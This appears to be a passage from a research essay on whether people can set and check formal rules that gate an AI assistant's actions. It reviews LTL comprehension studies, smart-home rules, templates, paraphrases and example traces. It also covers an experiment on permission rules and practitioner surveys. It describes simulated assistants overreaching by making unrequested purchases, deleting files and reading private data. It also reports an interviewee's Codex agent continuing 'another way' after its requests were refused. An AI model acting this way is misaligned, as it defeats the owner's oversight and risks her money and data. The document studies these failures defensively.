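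The contact list will sometimes be wrong, for instance when the owner's sister writes from a new address or a former colleague is still on it. But the owner can read the list and correct it herself, which is much harder to do with a judge's criteria for who counts as a stranger.

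## Whether people without training can write and read formal rules

An assistant's owner can check a contact list by reading it, but needs some knowledge of logic to check a formula such as G ( delete(x) → O confirm(x) ). Most of the evidence on how people handle temporal logic comes from students and researchers who have studied it and would presumably do better than a typical owner.

### How often trained people get formulas wrong

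In a talk on robot planning, a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL, and an audience with some knowledge of the subject did not notice. That incident led Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) to test how well people understand LTL. They ran four rounds over two years:

- 90 students in a university logic course wrote questions for one another and answered them, which helped the researchers find the questions that exposed misunderstandings.
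- 57 students who took the course a year later answered 19 questions each, including some from the first round.
- 29 researchers, most of them in formal methods, answered nine each.
- 11 students from a third year of the course answered 19 similar questions while explaining their reasoning aloud.

In the last three rounds, participants translated English sentences into formulas and formulas into English, and decided whether a given trace satisfied a given formula. The questions were about simple things, such as a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

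All these participants had some exposure to LTL. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, included beginners. Students in an embedded systems course answered one set of questions after only reading their textbook, and a harder set after a lecture. Two other groups answered questions about both ordinary LTL and a version for traces that end. One group was students learning to build self-programming agents, and the other was attendees of a research symposium on temporal logic, possibly with some of their colleagues.

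| Group | Formulas written wrongly | Formulas misread |
|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 11 logic students, thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |
| 31 beginners, after reading a textbook | 66% | 48% |
| 24 students from the same course, after a lecture | 63% | 39% |
| 40 students of self-programming agents | 21–25% | 16% |
| 24 symposium respondents | 34% | 20% |

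Every group made more mistakes writing formulas than reading them. Small differences between rows mean little, because the groups answered different questions and some of the symposium respondents had only 15 minutes.

The 57 logic students wrote 285 formulas, and 18 of those counted as wrong were correct for a reading of the sentence that the researchers had not intended. For example, "Blue will turn on" could mean that the light must be off first.

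Participants did best at judging traces. In the later study, the students of self-programming agents got 2 to 3 percent of these questions wrong, and the symposium respondents got 8 percent wrong. The beginners got 27 percent wrong before the lecture and 20 percent wrong after it.

### Formulas that allow more than their authors meant

The most common mistake in writing was to leave out G, "always". Suppose the assistant's owner writes her rule R2, "delete nothing I have not confirmed", for a message a as

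delete(a) → O confirm(a)

Without G, the formula applies only to the first event in the trace. If the agent searches the inbox first and then deletes something without confirmation, the formula still holds, because the first event was not a deletion. In each of the last three rounds of the 2022 study, including the one with researchers, at least one answer to every writing question was missing a G.

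People can also leave out a G inside a formula. Someone who wants an agent to send nothing after she revokes its access might write G ( revoke → ¬send ). This forbids sending only at the moment of revocation, so the agent may send a message one step later. The rule she wants is G ( revoke → G ¬send ).

Another mistake caught experts as well as students. Greenman and colleagues asked for a formula meaning that a red light is on exactly once, and 14 people gave a version of

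F ( red ∧ X G ¬red )

This formula requires that the light come on at some point, then go off and stay off. It allows the light to go on and off any number of times before that. If "red" stood for sending an invoice, the agent could send the invoice five times and still satisfy the formula, as long as it didn't send it again after the fifth.

People misread "until" in two ways. About half of the 57 logic students, and nine of the 11 who thought aloud, overlooked at least once that p U q ("p until q") requires q to happen eventually. Others believed that p has to stop when q begins. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "not(cookie) until homework-done". Under the second misreading, a child would have to eat a cookie the moment the homework is finished, but the formula only stops forbidding it. An owner with this misconception might expect her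 assistant to delete a message as soon as she confirms it.

Several of these mistakes make a rule too weak, so no false alarm would warn the owner that something was wrong.

English keywords do not necessarily help. Some of the 2022 participants used a version of LTL in which the operator X, "next", was called "after". Several wrote formulas like "Red after (not Red)", as one would in English. The software accepted them but applied "after" only to what followed it, which gave them a different meaning. For the last round, Greenman and colleagues renamed the operator "next_state", which seemed to help.

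### Judging whether a rule is good enough

An owner who lets a model write the formula still has to decide whether to accept it. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested a similar decision with 62 adults, 49 of them unfamiliar with formal methods. Participants saw a simple game of capture the flag on a grid and a rule for the blue team in signal temporal logic, which adds time limits to LTL. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win the game. If not, they had to say whether no plan could obey the rule or some plan that obeyed it would lose.

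Each person received instructions and practice questions with feedback, then judged 30 rules and earned money for each correct answer. On average they got 45 percent right. Half of the rules in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent.

Participants tended to answer "valid". They were right more often than wrong about valid rules, but the reverse was true for rules that could let blue lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. The researchers also reanalysed the trace questions from the 2022 LTL study and found signs of the same bias. Participants in that study had more trouble recognising when a trace broke a formula than when it satisfied one.

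Wrongly accepting a bad safety rule is worse than wrongly rejecting a good one, because the owner may lose her mail instead of just having to rephrase the rule.

People trained in formal methods scored somewhat higher on average, though their scores varied widely. They were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong.

Participants had to work out the consequences of a rule for a whole game, which is harder than checking a translation. An owner might only need to confirm that a formula matches her sentence. But if she wants to know whether the rule will protect her whatever the agent does, she faces much the same problem as the participants.

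Researchers have often assumed that people can understand formal rules. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal-logic rules as interpretable by humans, but none had tested this on anyone other than its authors.

### Rules that people already write for their homes

Many people without training write rules for smart home devices. They use trigger-action rules, which have the form "if this happens, then do that". A rule may also have a condition, as in "if someone comes home while it is dark, turn on the hall light".

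Most such rules are simple. *Language and Temporal Aspects* (Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro, 2023) cites a study by Ur and colleagues, which found that 77.9 percent of 1,590 smart-home programs needed only one trigger and one action. It also cites Huang and Cakmak, who found that users often confused events with states in such rules. An event happens at a moment (it starts to rain), while a state lasts (it is raining).

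Andrao and colleagues examined whether word choice could prevent this confusion. They gave 11 Italian speakers who had never programmed 24 everyday scenarios, and asked them to build a rule to fit each one by choosing a conjunction and a verb form. Participants associated "as soon as" with events and "while" with states. They used "if" and "when" for both, sometimes without realising it. One participant said "when" meant as soon as someone starts talking, but elsewhere said "when it rains" describes something that lasts.

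The same ambiguity could weaken a rule for an assistant. "When I go on holiday, don't answer clients" should cover the whole holiday. If the software treats going on holiday as an event, the rule might apply only at the moment of departure, much like the formula missing its inner G. A settings page that offered "while I am on holiday" would avoid the problem. The study was small and in Italian, so the best wording in English may be different.

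Rules that work separately can also interfere with one another. In *TAPFixer*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) give the example of one rule that turns on a light and another that turns it off when the room is bright. Together, they make the light flicker. Their software, TAPFixer, builds a model of the rules and the house, including delays and effects such as a heater warming a room. It searches for cases that break a stated requirement, such as "if no one is at home, the heater should be off", and proposes changes to the rules. On 1,177 rules and 53 requirements, it repaired 86.65 percent of the problems it found.

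In *Automation Configuration in Smart Home Systems*, Anik, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied 190 discussions about automation rules on the forum of Home Assistant, a popular open-source system. In 129 of them, someone had written a rule that did not work and wanted to know why. Six checking tools detected at most 14 of these 129 faults and fixed none. People who succeed rarely ask for help on a forum, so the study does not show how often home-made rules fail. It does suggest that many people can write a first version of a rule but cannot work out why it fails.

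A faulty lighting rule is easier to notice than a faulty rule for an assistant, because the owner soon sees that the lights are off. If R2 is missing a G, she may not find out until the agent deletes something important.

### Templates

People who think end users can set formal rules reply that users don't need to see the notation, because software could offer sentences with blanks to fill in and build the formula from the answers.

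*VISPEC* (Hoxha, Mavridis and Fainekos, 2015) reports the most favourable results. Its graphical editor, ViSpec, produces formulas in metric temporal logic, another extension of LTL with time limits. The user chooses a pattern such as "always" or "eventually always", then fills in the times in a sentence and selects a matching picture of how a signal should behave. Coloured blocks on a timeline represent the parts of the rule, and the user connects them to make longer rules.

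Twenty university students with no experience working with requirements and ten people from industry with such experience used ViSpec after a 90-second tutorial. Each had up to 45 minutes to turn ten English requirements about a car into formulas, and specialists graded the results from 1 to 5. The students averaged 4.43 and the industry group 4.76.

The scale was lenient for formulas meant to be enforced, because a gate would enforce them as written, including any errors. Only a 5 meant that the formula was completely accurate. A 4 meant that automated tools could help correct it, and a 3 meant that a specialist could easily correct it.

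The students were also mostly engineers and computer scientists, and the requirements already used wording close to the templates. One was "In the first 40 seconds, vehicle speed should always be less than 160." An owner would have to turn "don't let it go mad with my money" into something that precise by herself. Hoxha and colleagues had no comparison group that wrote formulas by hand, so their study does not measure how much the editor helped. They also found no link between the time people spent on a step and whether they got it right, which they took as a sign that users were unaware of their mistakes.

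AutoTap, a system that Lefan Zhang and colleagues presented in 2019, lets users fill in templates to state what should always or never be true in their homes. The software translates these statements into linear temporal logic (LTL), then writes trigger-action rules that satisfy them or repairs the user's existing rules. In a user study, novices made significantly fewer mistakes with the templates than when they wrote trigger-action rules themselves. An agent's gate can enforce the "never" statements directly, so it would not need to generate or repair trigger-action rules.

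Templates cover only the patterns someone has anticipated. Hoxha and colleagues found that their editor became harder to use as they made it more expressive, so they restricted it to a few widely used kinds of rule. For an assistant, a short list of templates might cover many of the rules people want. "Never do [action] until I have [confirmed it]" would cover R2, and "never send anyone more than [amount] per [period]" would cover R1, the daily spending limit. A template could present R3, the rule about strangers and health, but a judge would still have to decide which messages the rule covers.

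### Paraphrases

Software could also translate the formula back into ordinary language and ask the owner whether that is what she meant, but the evidence for this is weaker.

Siu and colleagues showed participants some rules as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy, so the symbols were evidently not their only difficulty. However, the text was a fairly literal translation of the formulas, and more natural wording might have worked better.

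Natural English paraphrases of formal rules are hard to generate reliably. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes the LTL Tutor, a free website for practising linear temporal logic (LTL). The tutor uses fixed English phrases for common patterns and translates everything else piece by piece. It translated one formula as "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds". The developers call such output confusing, but they decided against using a language model because it might produce a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning.

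In *Remind Me To Check The Stove Before I Leave The House*, Chan, Gharat and colleagues (2026) tested a system that did use language models. Forty people recruited online described smart-home reminders to a chat assistant in their own words. The assistant asked for missing details, restated the reminder and waited for the user to confirm it. Other models then wrote a short program to decide when the reminder should appear.

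Although users had confirmed the wording, only 45.5 percent of the 233 programs did what they had asked for. The most common requests were simple ones for a particular time. The system did worst on a scenario about forgetting food in a microwave, where only two of twelve programs were correct. The twelve people had each described a reminder that depended on a sequence of events, such as the microwave finishing and three minutes passing with the food still inside.

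Users could not have caught these errors from the restatement, because the assistant produced it from the conversation before the program existed. They could confirm only that the assistant had understood their sentence. They gave the system an average usability score of 79.8 out of 100, which usually counts as good, but they had no chance to see whether their reminders worked.

Chan and colleagues then redesigned the system, and in a test with ten new people it got 76.7 percent of 60 reminders right. The first version used GPT-4o, an old model by current standards, and a newer one would probably write better programs. But a better model would not fix the confirmation step, because a paraphrase is only useful as a check if it comes from the formula or program that the software will run.

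Even then, a paraphrase that repeats an ambiguous word such as "until" would not show the owner which meaning the formula has.

### Example traces

Software can show what a rule would allow instead of describing the rule. Siu and colleagues recommend showing people sample runs alongside a rule, though they did not test this. The LTL studies offer some support for the idea, since participants judged traces more accurately than they wrote or read formulas. An owner's task could be even easier than judging traces was for the participants, because she would only have to say whether she wants her assistant to be able to do what a trace shows, not work out whether a formula accepts it.

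The difficulty is choosing which traces to show. The LTL Tutor's method might carry over to assistants. To create wrong answers for its multiple-choice questions, the tutor alters the correct formula according to a catalogue of known misconceptions, for example by removing a G. If a learner picks an altered formula, the tutor shows a trace that illustrates the difference. By April 2025, 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, 23 percent of them wrongly, and a missing G was again the most common error. Prasad and colleagues do not report whether the feedback improved anyone's understanding.

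Software could alter a translated rule in the same way before asking the owner to approve it. For R2, two short traces are enough to separate the right formula from three plausible mistakes:

| Formula | Agent searches, then deletes a | Owner confirms a, then agent deletes a |
|---|---|---|
| G ( delete(a) → O confirm(a) ) | Broken | Kept |
| delete(a) → O confirm(a) | Kept | Kept |
| G ( confirm(a) → O delete(a) ) | Kept | Broken |
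| G ( delete(a) → confirm(a) ) | Broken | Broken |

The second formula lacks G, and the third has its halves swapped. The fourth lacks O, so a confirmation counts only if it occurs at the moment of deletion. If the owner would forbid the first sequence and allow the second, only the correct formula matches both of her decisions.

### Asking an owner to approve a rule

Asking owners to approve each translated formula might do little good. Suppose a model translates 100 rules and gets 10 wrong, and owners reject 4 of the 10 wrong formulas and, by mistake, 18 of the 90 right ones. They would accept 78 formulas, 6 of them wrong. The error rate among accepted rules would fall only from 10 percent to just under 8 percent, and owners would have to rewrite 18 rules that were fine.

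These numbers are invented, but the experiments make them plausible for people reading formal notation. Given the bias towards accepting rules, owners might catch even fewer of the wrong ones. They might also trust a rule more after approving it.

Rewording the question could reduce that bias, because "Is this rule correct?" encourages people to say yes. Siu and colleagues suggest letting people choose between several rules instead of judging one. The software could also show a mix of example traces that the rule permits and traces that it blocks, and ask about each, "Should the assistant be allowed to do this?" If someone said yes every time, their answers would not match the rule.

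It is unclear how well this would work for a language-model assistant, because participants in the experiments judged lights, locomotives, a game and household devices. An assistant's owner knows her inbox much better than the participants knew a capture-the-flag grid, which should help her recognise an outcome she doesn't want. But she may be less patient than someone who is paid for correct answers.

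The examples also have to reveal when a term in the rule is matched to the wrong actions, such as when "delete" covers only permanent deletion. One of the sequences should therefore include the step "the assistant moves an unconfirmed message to the trash", and the user should be asked whether she would allow it.

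## Whether rules that users set themselves protect them

How much a rule protects the owner depends on what she chose to forbid and how she answers when a rule makes the agent ask her, even if she has approved the right rule, the software has linked its words to the right tools, and the gate enforces it every time. Yan tested this in August 2026 with people outside the software industry.

### An experiment with four rules

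Yan recruited US residents through UserTesting, an online research panel, and paid each of them $10 for a session of about 11 minutes. The 113 people in the analysis supervised the same simulated assistant through a simulated day, as it sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the errands, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying $12 of travel insurance that nobody had asked for.

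The participants worked under one of three arrangements:

- Full approval: 34 people allowed or denied every action.
- Automatic review: a model had sorted the actions beforehand. It let eight run and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. This group had 44 people.
- Own rules: 35 people first set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action, namely spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and nothing was preselected. Five harmless actions fell outside all four categories and ran automatically.

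Yan fixed the category of every action in advance, so a classifier's mistakes could not affect the results.

| | Full approval | Automatic review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests for approval per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent on decisions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, people who set their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who had to approve each action (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), letting through about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person. They blocked 14.5 points less than people with automatic review (3.2 to 25.8), letting through about 1.0 more per person. Most necessary actions went ahead in every group, and "never" rules stopped only 11 of 385 necessary actions.

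The rules reduced interruptions but did not clearly save time. The adjusted estimate was 12.9 seconds saved compared with full approval, with an interval from 46.3 seconds saved to 20.6 seconds lost. Setting the four rules took about 31 seconds on average. A real user would do this only once, so the rules might save more time over a month than they did in one day.

All three groups reported a high level of control, with no reliable difference between them. The people who let through the most overreach felt as much in control as the others, so users may sincerely report that their rules work even when those rules stop very little.

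### How the overreach got through

Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. Between them they faced 245 cases of overreach, seven each:

- 31 fell under a "never" rule, and the software blocked all of them.
- 15 fell under an "allow" rule and ran automatically.
- 199 fell under an "ask" rule. Participants approved 133 and denied 66.

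So 148 unrequested actions ran, and the user had personally approved 133 of them. The software enforced every rule exactly as written.

R2, "delete nothing I have not confirmed", is also an "ask" rule. Even if a gate enforces it perfectly, the owner can still lose a file by confirming a deletion she should have refused. In Yan's study, 17 of the 29 people whose deletion rule was "ask" let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that had nothing to do with the trip.

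These are the shares of participants who approved each unrequested action when the software asked them:

| Unrequested action | Full approval | Automatic review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
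| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

People with their own rules approved all seven most often. Selection could explain part of this. Someone who strongly objects to an agent reading her bank records would choose "never" and would not see the request, so the people who did see it may have been more lenient already. But selection can't explain the whole difference. Even if every automatic decision is counted as a refusal, the 133 approvals are 54 percent of all 245 cases, compared with 40 and 46 percent in the other two groups.

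Yan's study does not identify the cause. Fatigue is unlikely, because this group answered fewer requests than the full-approval group. People who had just set rules may have felt that they had already been careful, but nobody has tested that.

### Stating a preference and committing to a rule

Yan describes the result as a gap between expressing a preference and committing to a rule that decides later cases. Readers can examine the result more closely in Yan's data because participants answered two example questions about each category before the day began. For spending, one question was about a small fee that the task required, and the other was about an optional extra.

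With 35 people and four categories, there were 140 pairs of answers. In 66 pairs, the two answers differed, so no single rule could have matched both. In another 52, the person wanted to be asked both times. In the remaining 22, the person gave the same firm answer twice, either "allow" or "never". Eleven of these pairs led to the matching rule, and ten led to "ask".

Reluctance to commit, in the strict sense, explains about ten of the 114 "ask" rules. Nearly all the others came from people who had asked for case-by-case decisions or whose answers did not fit a single rule. Two examples are weak evidence of anyone's settled preferences, but they suggest the broad categories were a bigger obstacle than the participants' indecision.

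During the day, participants also approved 24 of the 56 unrequested actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take but had covered with "ask" rules. Some may have had good reason to change their minds once they saw the details. A "never" rule would have blocked those 24 actions, which would have protected participants who later regretted approving them but been a nuisance to those who did not.

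### Objections to the comparison

Firm rules were at a disadvantage because spending, sending and deleting each included both necessary actions and overreach. Setting all four rules to "never" would have stopped all seven cases of overreach, but also six of the eleven necessary actions, including the ride to the airport. The strictest rules that would have let the agent complete every errand without asking were "never" for private information and "allow" for everything else, and they would have blocked only two of the seven cases of overreach. Without blocking part of the task, no set of firm rules could have matched the 59.6 percent that full approval achieved.

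Private information was the exception, because both actions in that category were overreach. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for it, and only ten chose "never". They could not know that the errands would never require private data. If everyone had chosen "never" for this category and kept their other decisions the same, the group would have blocked 54 percent of the overreach, level with automatic review and about five points below full approval.

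Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more people for the own-rules group alone, which could bias the comparison. The later recruits do not explain the result, because it also appears in the original random sample. There, people with their own rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than the full-approval group (interval 9.8 to 40.2) and 19.0 points less than the automatic-review group (4.4 to 33.5). But that sample included only 16 people with their own rules, compared with 34 and 44 in the other groups. Such an uneven split would be unlikely if everyone had an equal chance of joining each group and finishing. If more people gave up when they had to set rules, those who stayed may not have been typical.

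The difference from automatic review is also less certain than its interval suggests. Testing several differences at once makes it more likely that one will look real by chance. When Yan corrected for running six tests, the difference from full approval remained significant (p = 0.009), but the difference from automatic review did not (p = 0.068). Yan's two preregistered predictions, that rules would save time and would match people's earlier preferences better, both failed.

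The automatic review was also unusually good, since the model referred every case of overreach to the user. Anthropic's reviewer for Claude Code let some real overreach through, and users can't refuse an action if the reviewer doesn't refer it to them.

The simulation put nobody's real money or mail at risk, and 18 decisions are too few to tire anyone. In Anthropic's experiment with a coding agent, refusals became rarer as requests accumulated, so full approval might lose its advantage over a week of real use.

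An action that goes beyond the errands isn't necessarily harmful, and most people were happy for the assistant to call the airport. Excluding that call lowers the approval rates in all three groups, but people with their own rules still approved about 61 percent of the remaining requests, compared with 32 percent in the group with full approval.

Yan was the sole author, so no co-author could challenge the choice of which actions counted as overreach. The preregistration, released records and analysis code make the work easier for others to check. The study had no formal ethics review because Yan had no access to a review board. The lack of review matters more for the participants' protection than for the accuracy of the figures. Participants gave informed consent, and the simulation used no real accounts.

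Despite these objections, the study still shows that, in a short simulated session, four broad rules protected people less than approving everything did, and that feeling in control is a poor guide to protection. It does not establish that automatic review protects people better than their own rules do. It also does not show that writing rules makes people careless, because the three arrangements differed in several ways.

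### Whether narrower rules would do better

A limit on amounts, like R1, would not have helped on this day. The necessary ride cost $35, while the unrequested insurance and lounge pass cost $12 and $25. A cap of $30 per payment would have blocked the ride and allowed both extras. R1, which limits payments to any one person to $200 a day, would have allowed all three. It protects against a large loss, which the simulated assistant never risked.

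Rules about narrower kinds of action would have done better:

| Rule | Overreach it stops | Necessary actions of a similar kind |
|---|---|---|
| Never post publicly | The post about travelling | Messages to the host, the roommate and a colleague |
| Never phone anyone | The call to the airport | The same messages |
| Never delete anything permanently | The deletion of the timesheet | Moving a promotional email to the trash |
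| Never open my bank account | Reading the transactions | None |
| Never read my private messages | Reading the messages | None |

Together, these five rules would have stopped five of the seven cases without asking the user anything. They would have let the necessary actions through, except perhaps the deletion of a duplicate itinerary, which the third rule might block if the assistant bypassed the trash. A gate can enforce all five rules from the tool call alone, as long as the tools keep these actions separate.

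But such rules are easy to choose once you have seen the script. Participants had to set theirs before they knew what the assistant would try, and someone who writes five rules for next month may not choose the ones she needs. The two purchases would still get through unless the owner had a rule such as "buy only what I asked for", which would require a judge to decide what she had asked for. Yan proposes a later experiment comparing broad and narrow rules, to find out whether narrow ones reduce the use of "ask" without taking too long to set up or blocking necessary actions.

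### Turning one decision into a rule

Software could spare the owner that guesswork by deriving narrow rules from decisions she already makes. Yan suggests that if the owner keeps approving messages to the same person, the software could propose an "allow" rule for that person and keep asking about new recipients. The rule would take effect only after she confirmed it.

Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, built a system for comparing designs of this kind. It combines an agent that can run with different permission assistants and software that tests the assistants automatically. They implemented six assistants that involve the user in different ways, and tested each in three scenarios with three synthetic responders (programs that stand in for users). Yan describes one of the assistants as turning a single user decision into a broader rule. In the simulated tests, a rule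 that suited the case it came from did not always suit a later one.

A user's decision about one case is compatible with many rules. Brigham and colleagues give the example of an email that asks the agent to forward the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a real relative or a stranger, and perhaps only the user can tell. If she approves, she might mean that this person may have these details, that relatives may have them, or that the agent may answer anyone who asks about the reunion, which would expose the family to strangers.

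Brigham and colleagues found that user input could make agents significantly safer and more private, and that help from a model could reduce the effort of deciding. No assistant was best in every situation. The responders were programs, so the tests show what would happen if people answered in the ways the researchers chose. Yan measured how real people answered and found that they approved many requests that a careful responder would have refused. Brigham and colleagues also conclude that designers have to allow for permission fatigue.

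Some products already turn a single approval into a broader rule. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, asks the user to approve the exact text of a command, but "always allow" covers more than that text. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, OpenCode decides how much of the command to keep in the rule by using a list of about 130 entries generated by a language model. Because of this list, which the user did not write, choosing "always allow" for one `git commit` command permits every later `git commit`, whatever its details, but not other git commands.

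*Hedwig* (2026) describes a system that predicts when an agent should check in with a developer, instead of following a fixed rule. It uses a simple statistical model trained on the developer's past decisions. The agent's memory also holds hard constraints and softer guidance. Each check-in includes a short explanation of what triggered it and, where relevant, how it relates to earlier decisions. The system adapts to the developer, but this means the limit on what the agent does without checking in can shift as her habits change.

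### What practitioners do with permissions

Habits are a doubtful basis for a rule, according to a study of people who approve agents' actions at work. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 other people to see whether the same patterns appeared more widely. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permissions. The researchers recruited respondents through professional contacts and social media, so the percentages describe this sample and not programmers in general.

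About a third of the respondents (33.6 percent) said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and a fifth approved requests by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, and that software should not treat it as evidence of a lasting preference. This is a problem for any system that learns from approvals. It also weakens Yan's suggestion, because someone who approves requests without reading them may confirm a proposed rule the same way.

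The practitioners were more willing than Yan's participants to decide in advance. About half (50.5 percent) constrained their agents before a task began, while 22.4 percent refused blanket permissions and preferred to answer each request. 61.7 percent said they would never give an agent sensitive data, and 56.1 percent said the same of full administrator rights. By comparison, ten of Yan's 35 participants chose "never" for private information.

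Professional knowledge and the kind of limit may each explain part of this difference. An interviewee described directories the agent could not touch and commands it could not use. Such limits rarely interfere with the work, so users lose little by committing to them. "Never spend money" is much harder to keep for someone who wants her assistant to book a taxi. Of the respondents, 56.1 percent also wanted finer controls than they had, and one said that confining the agent to chosen folders and tools would remove the need to watch it constantly.

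Another interviewee's experience shows an advantage of standing rules over case-by-case refusals. While debugging with Codex, this person refused several of its requests. The agent stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. A standing rule about the result, such as "never change files outside this folder", blocks every route to that result that passes through the monitor, not just the one the user refused.

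### Whether people keep and revise their rules

Yan's participants used their rules for a few minutes. Evidence from longer use comes mainly from programmers and suggests that they loosen their limits over time. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's usage data for Claude Code from February 2026. New users automatically approved every action in about 20 percent of sessions, and the share rises with experience. The data don't show whether this rise comes from justified trust or from weariness with approving actions.

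Developers write firm prohibitions, but often where nothing enforces them. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files, in which developers write instructions for Claude Code. Software picked out 4,661 passages with words such as "must" or "never", and a model classed 870 of them as security rules. The model then compared each security rule with Claude Code's built-in controls, such as permission rules and sandbox settings. Two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180 passages without seeing the model's answers.

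Only about 4 to 16 percent of the security rules had a matching control, depending on how close the match had to be. For example, a "deny" rule can block the command in "Do not run rails credentials", but no built-in control can enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because none can read what a commit contains. A developer could cover some of the unmatched rules by writing or installing an extra check. The percentages apply only to the security rules that the search found, which were about two-thirds of those in the files. Yan did not measure whether the developers had switched on the controls that did exist.

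The two kinds of rule look the same, and the developer isn't told which kind she has written. An assistant's owner would be in the same position if her settings page accepted R2 and R3 in identical text boxes but enforced only R2. The page could instead mark which rules are only guidance, a distinction TellOnce already makes.

Rules can also be hard to revise. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents generally let users change their permissions later. But narrow rules make these changes harder to get right, because there are more of them and they overlap. In the system that *AC4A* (2026) describes, if a user gives the agent access to her October calendar and later adds a broader permission that includes October, both remain in force. If she then deletes the October permission, the agent can still access that month under the broader one, and she has to notice this herself.
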